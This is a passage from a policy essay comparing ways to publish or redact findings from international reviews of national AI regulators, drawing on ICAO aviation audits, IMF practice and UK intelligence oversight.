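In aviation, fixing a problem found by a review can take years. In December 2012, ICAO found a significant safety concern in the way Haiti certified its airlines. Almost seven years later, in October 2019, ICAO's *Resolution of a Significant Safety Concern (SSC)* (2019) announced that Haiti had dealt with the immediate risk. Of the nine safety concerns still open at the end of 2024, one dated from 2018. If ICAO had waited for the repair before warning the public, passengers would have learned of Haiti's problem only after the immediate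 risk had passed.

A fixed deadline avoids that, but it can mean publishing a dangerous weakness before it is repaired. Software users who learn of a flaw can sometimes switch the software off or protect it in another way. If a country's regulator doesn't test for a dangerous capability, the people who live there can't switch to another regulator, although companies could at least stop relying on its approvals.

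Of the five findings, the one on the backlog of incident reports is best suited to a short delay. The regulator could clear the backlog in weeks, and companies would have little time to exploit it if the finding were then published. The publication deadline would also give the regulator a reason to start. A delay would help much less with the findings on staffing and ministers' powers, because publishing them would probably help get the problems fixed.

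### Redaction that someone else checks

Australia and Canada decided for themselves what to remove from their nuclear security reports, so readers had to trust that the blacked-out passages were dangerous to publish and not merely unflattering. A government would find it harder to hide embarrassing material if someone else had to approve each deletion.

The IMF's own staff already decide whether a passage that a government wants to delete meets the tests for deletion. But those tests concern market panic and unannounced policies, and no international peer review seems to give an outsider the final decision on deletions for national security. This is probably because the checker would need to see the secret material and understand why it was sensitive, and governments rarely let a foreigner overrule them on who sees secrets or what counts as sensitive.

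The closest working examples are domestic. In the United Kingdom, the Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of parliamentarians, reports on the intelligence agencies. The agencies can request deletions, but they must show the committee how publication would cause damage. The committee then publishes the same text it gave the prime minister, with asterisks in place of deletions, so readers can see where and how much text is missing.

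By law, the prime minister can overrule the committee and insist on a deletion. The prime minister can also delay a report. The committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference in October 2019, but he did not clear it until after the general election that December. The report was published only in July 2020, once parliament had a new committee. A checker that needs the government's clearance can prevent unjustified deletions and still be unable to publish the report in time for it to matter.

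For an AI review, the checker could be a panel of security-cleared people from several countries, or a judge or auditor from the reviewed state who does not answer to the ministry under review. The international panel would be more independent, but the reviewed state would have to show its secrets to more foreigners. A domestic judge could see everything, but outsiders might doubt the judge's independence in the countries where it mattered most. California's rule that developers must explain their redactions and keep the full text would help either checker, who could later compare the stated reason with the deleted passage.

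### The designs applied to the five findings

The table shows what would probably happen to the five findings under each design. It separates the three findings that are mainly embarrassing from the two that raise security concerns.

| Design | Who decides | Staffing, ministers' powers and backlog | Weights and tests | When the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split by subject | Review body, under rules agreed in advance | Public reads them in full | Other governments learn that a serious concern exists, without details | After adoption for the first three findings, never for the other two |
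| Public summary | Reviewers and reviewed state together | Public reads wording that the state accepts | Public reads a general phrase or nothing | When the state agrees to the text |
| Confidentiality that can be lost | Reviewed state, unless the review body votes to speak out | Public reads them if the state consents or stops co-operating | State keeps them, since the body could not safely reveal much | On consent, or after the vote |
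| Delay for repair | Review body, by a fixed date | Public reads them at the deadline, repaired or not | Regulator and developer learn first, the public after the repair or at the deadline | Weeks to months later, or longer if the body grants more time |
| Checked redaction | Independent checker | Public reads them in full | Public reads a version without the developer's name or the missing test | When the checker has finished |

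Splitting the findings by subject would release three in full and protect the other two. ICAO can separate its programmes this way because aviation has separate standards for safety and security. But the gap in the AI regulator's tests is both a failure of ordinary oversight and a security risk, so whoever classified that finding would in effect decide whether to publish it.

ICAO also lets all its member states read the technical details of a safety concern, which is far more sharing than AI developers would accept. A similar rule for AI would give the details of the weights finding to states whose intelligence services might want to steal the weights. The stricter rule for the security audits would be safer, but even a notice that only mentioned a serious concern in a country with four large developers would help a hostile service decide where to concentrate its efforts.

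Publishing statistics without names works for ICAO because it has audited almost 190 states in each programme, so nobody can tell which countries make up the 39% without properly qualified and empowered security inspectors. If a review body had examined only five AI regulators and reported that one had a gap in its tests, each country would be under suspicion, and anyone who knew the regulators well could probably guess which one it was.

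Visible redactions can also reveal which countries have a problem. Suppose the body reviews ten countries and three of them have a dangerous gap in their tests. If it blacks out a passage only where it finds a gap, readers can identify all three. If it withholds the chapter on tests from every report, as the IMF does with some of its debt-risk results, readers know only that each country has a 30% chance of having a gap.

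That protection lasts only as long as the other seven governments keep quiet. Each of them could gain by announcing that its tests had passed, as Oman did with its security audit, and if all seven did so, readers could again identify the remaining three. The body could forbid such announcements, but that would stop governments from telling their citizens something true and reassuring. A ban would also leave parliaments unable to tell a good regulator from a bad one on the subject where the difference might matter most.

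A delay can also undermine a redaction. If the body normally published within six weeks and one report was late, readers might conclude that reviewers had found something dangerous. Giving every report the same delay would prevent this, but the staffing finding would then reach parliament later because of a problem in some other country's tests. The body could instead publish the harmless findings at once and hold every country's security findings until a common date. A government still exposed on that date would ask for more time, and granting the request would reveal that its repairs were unfinished.
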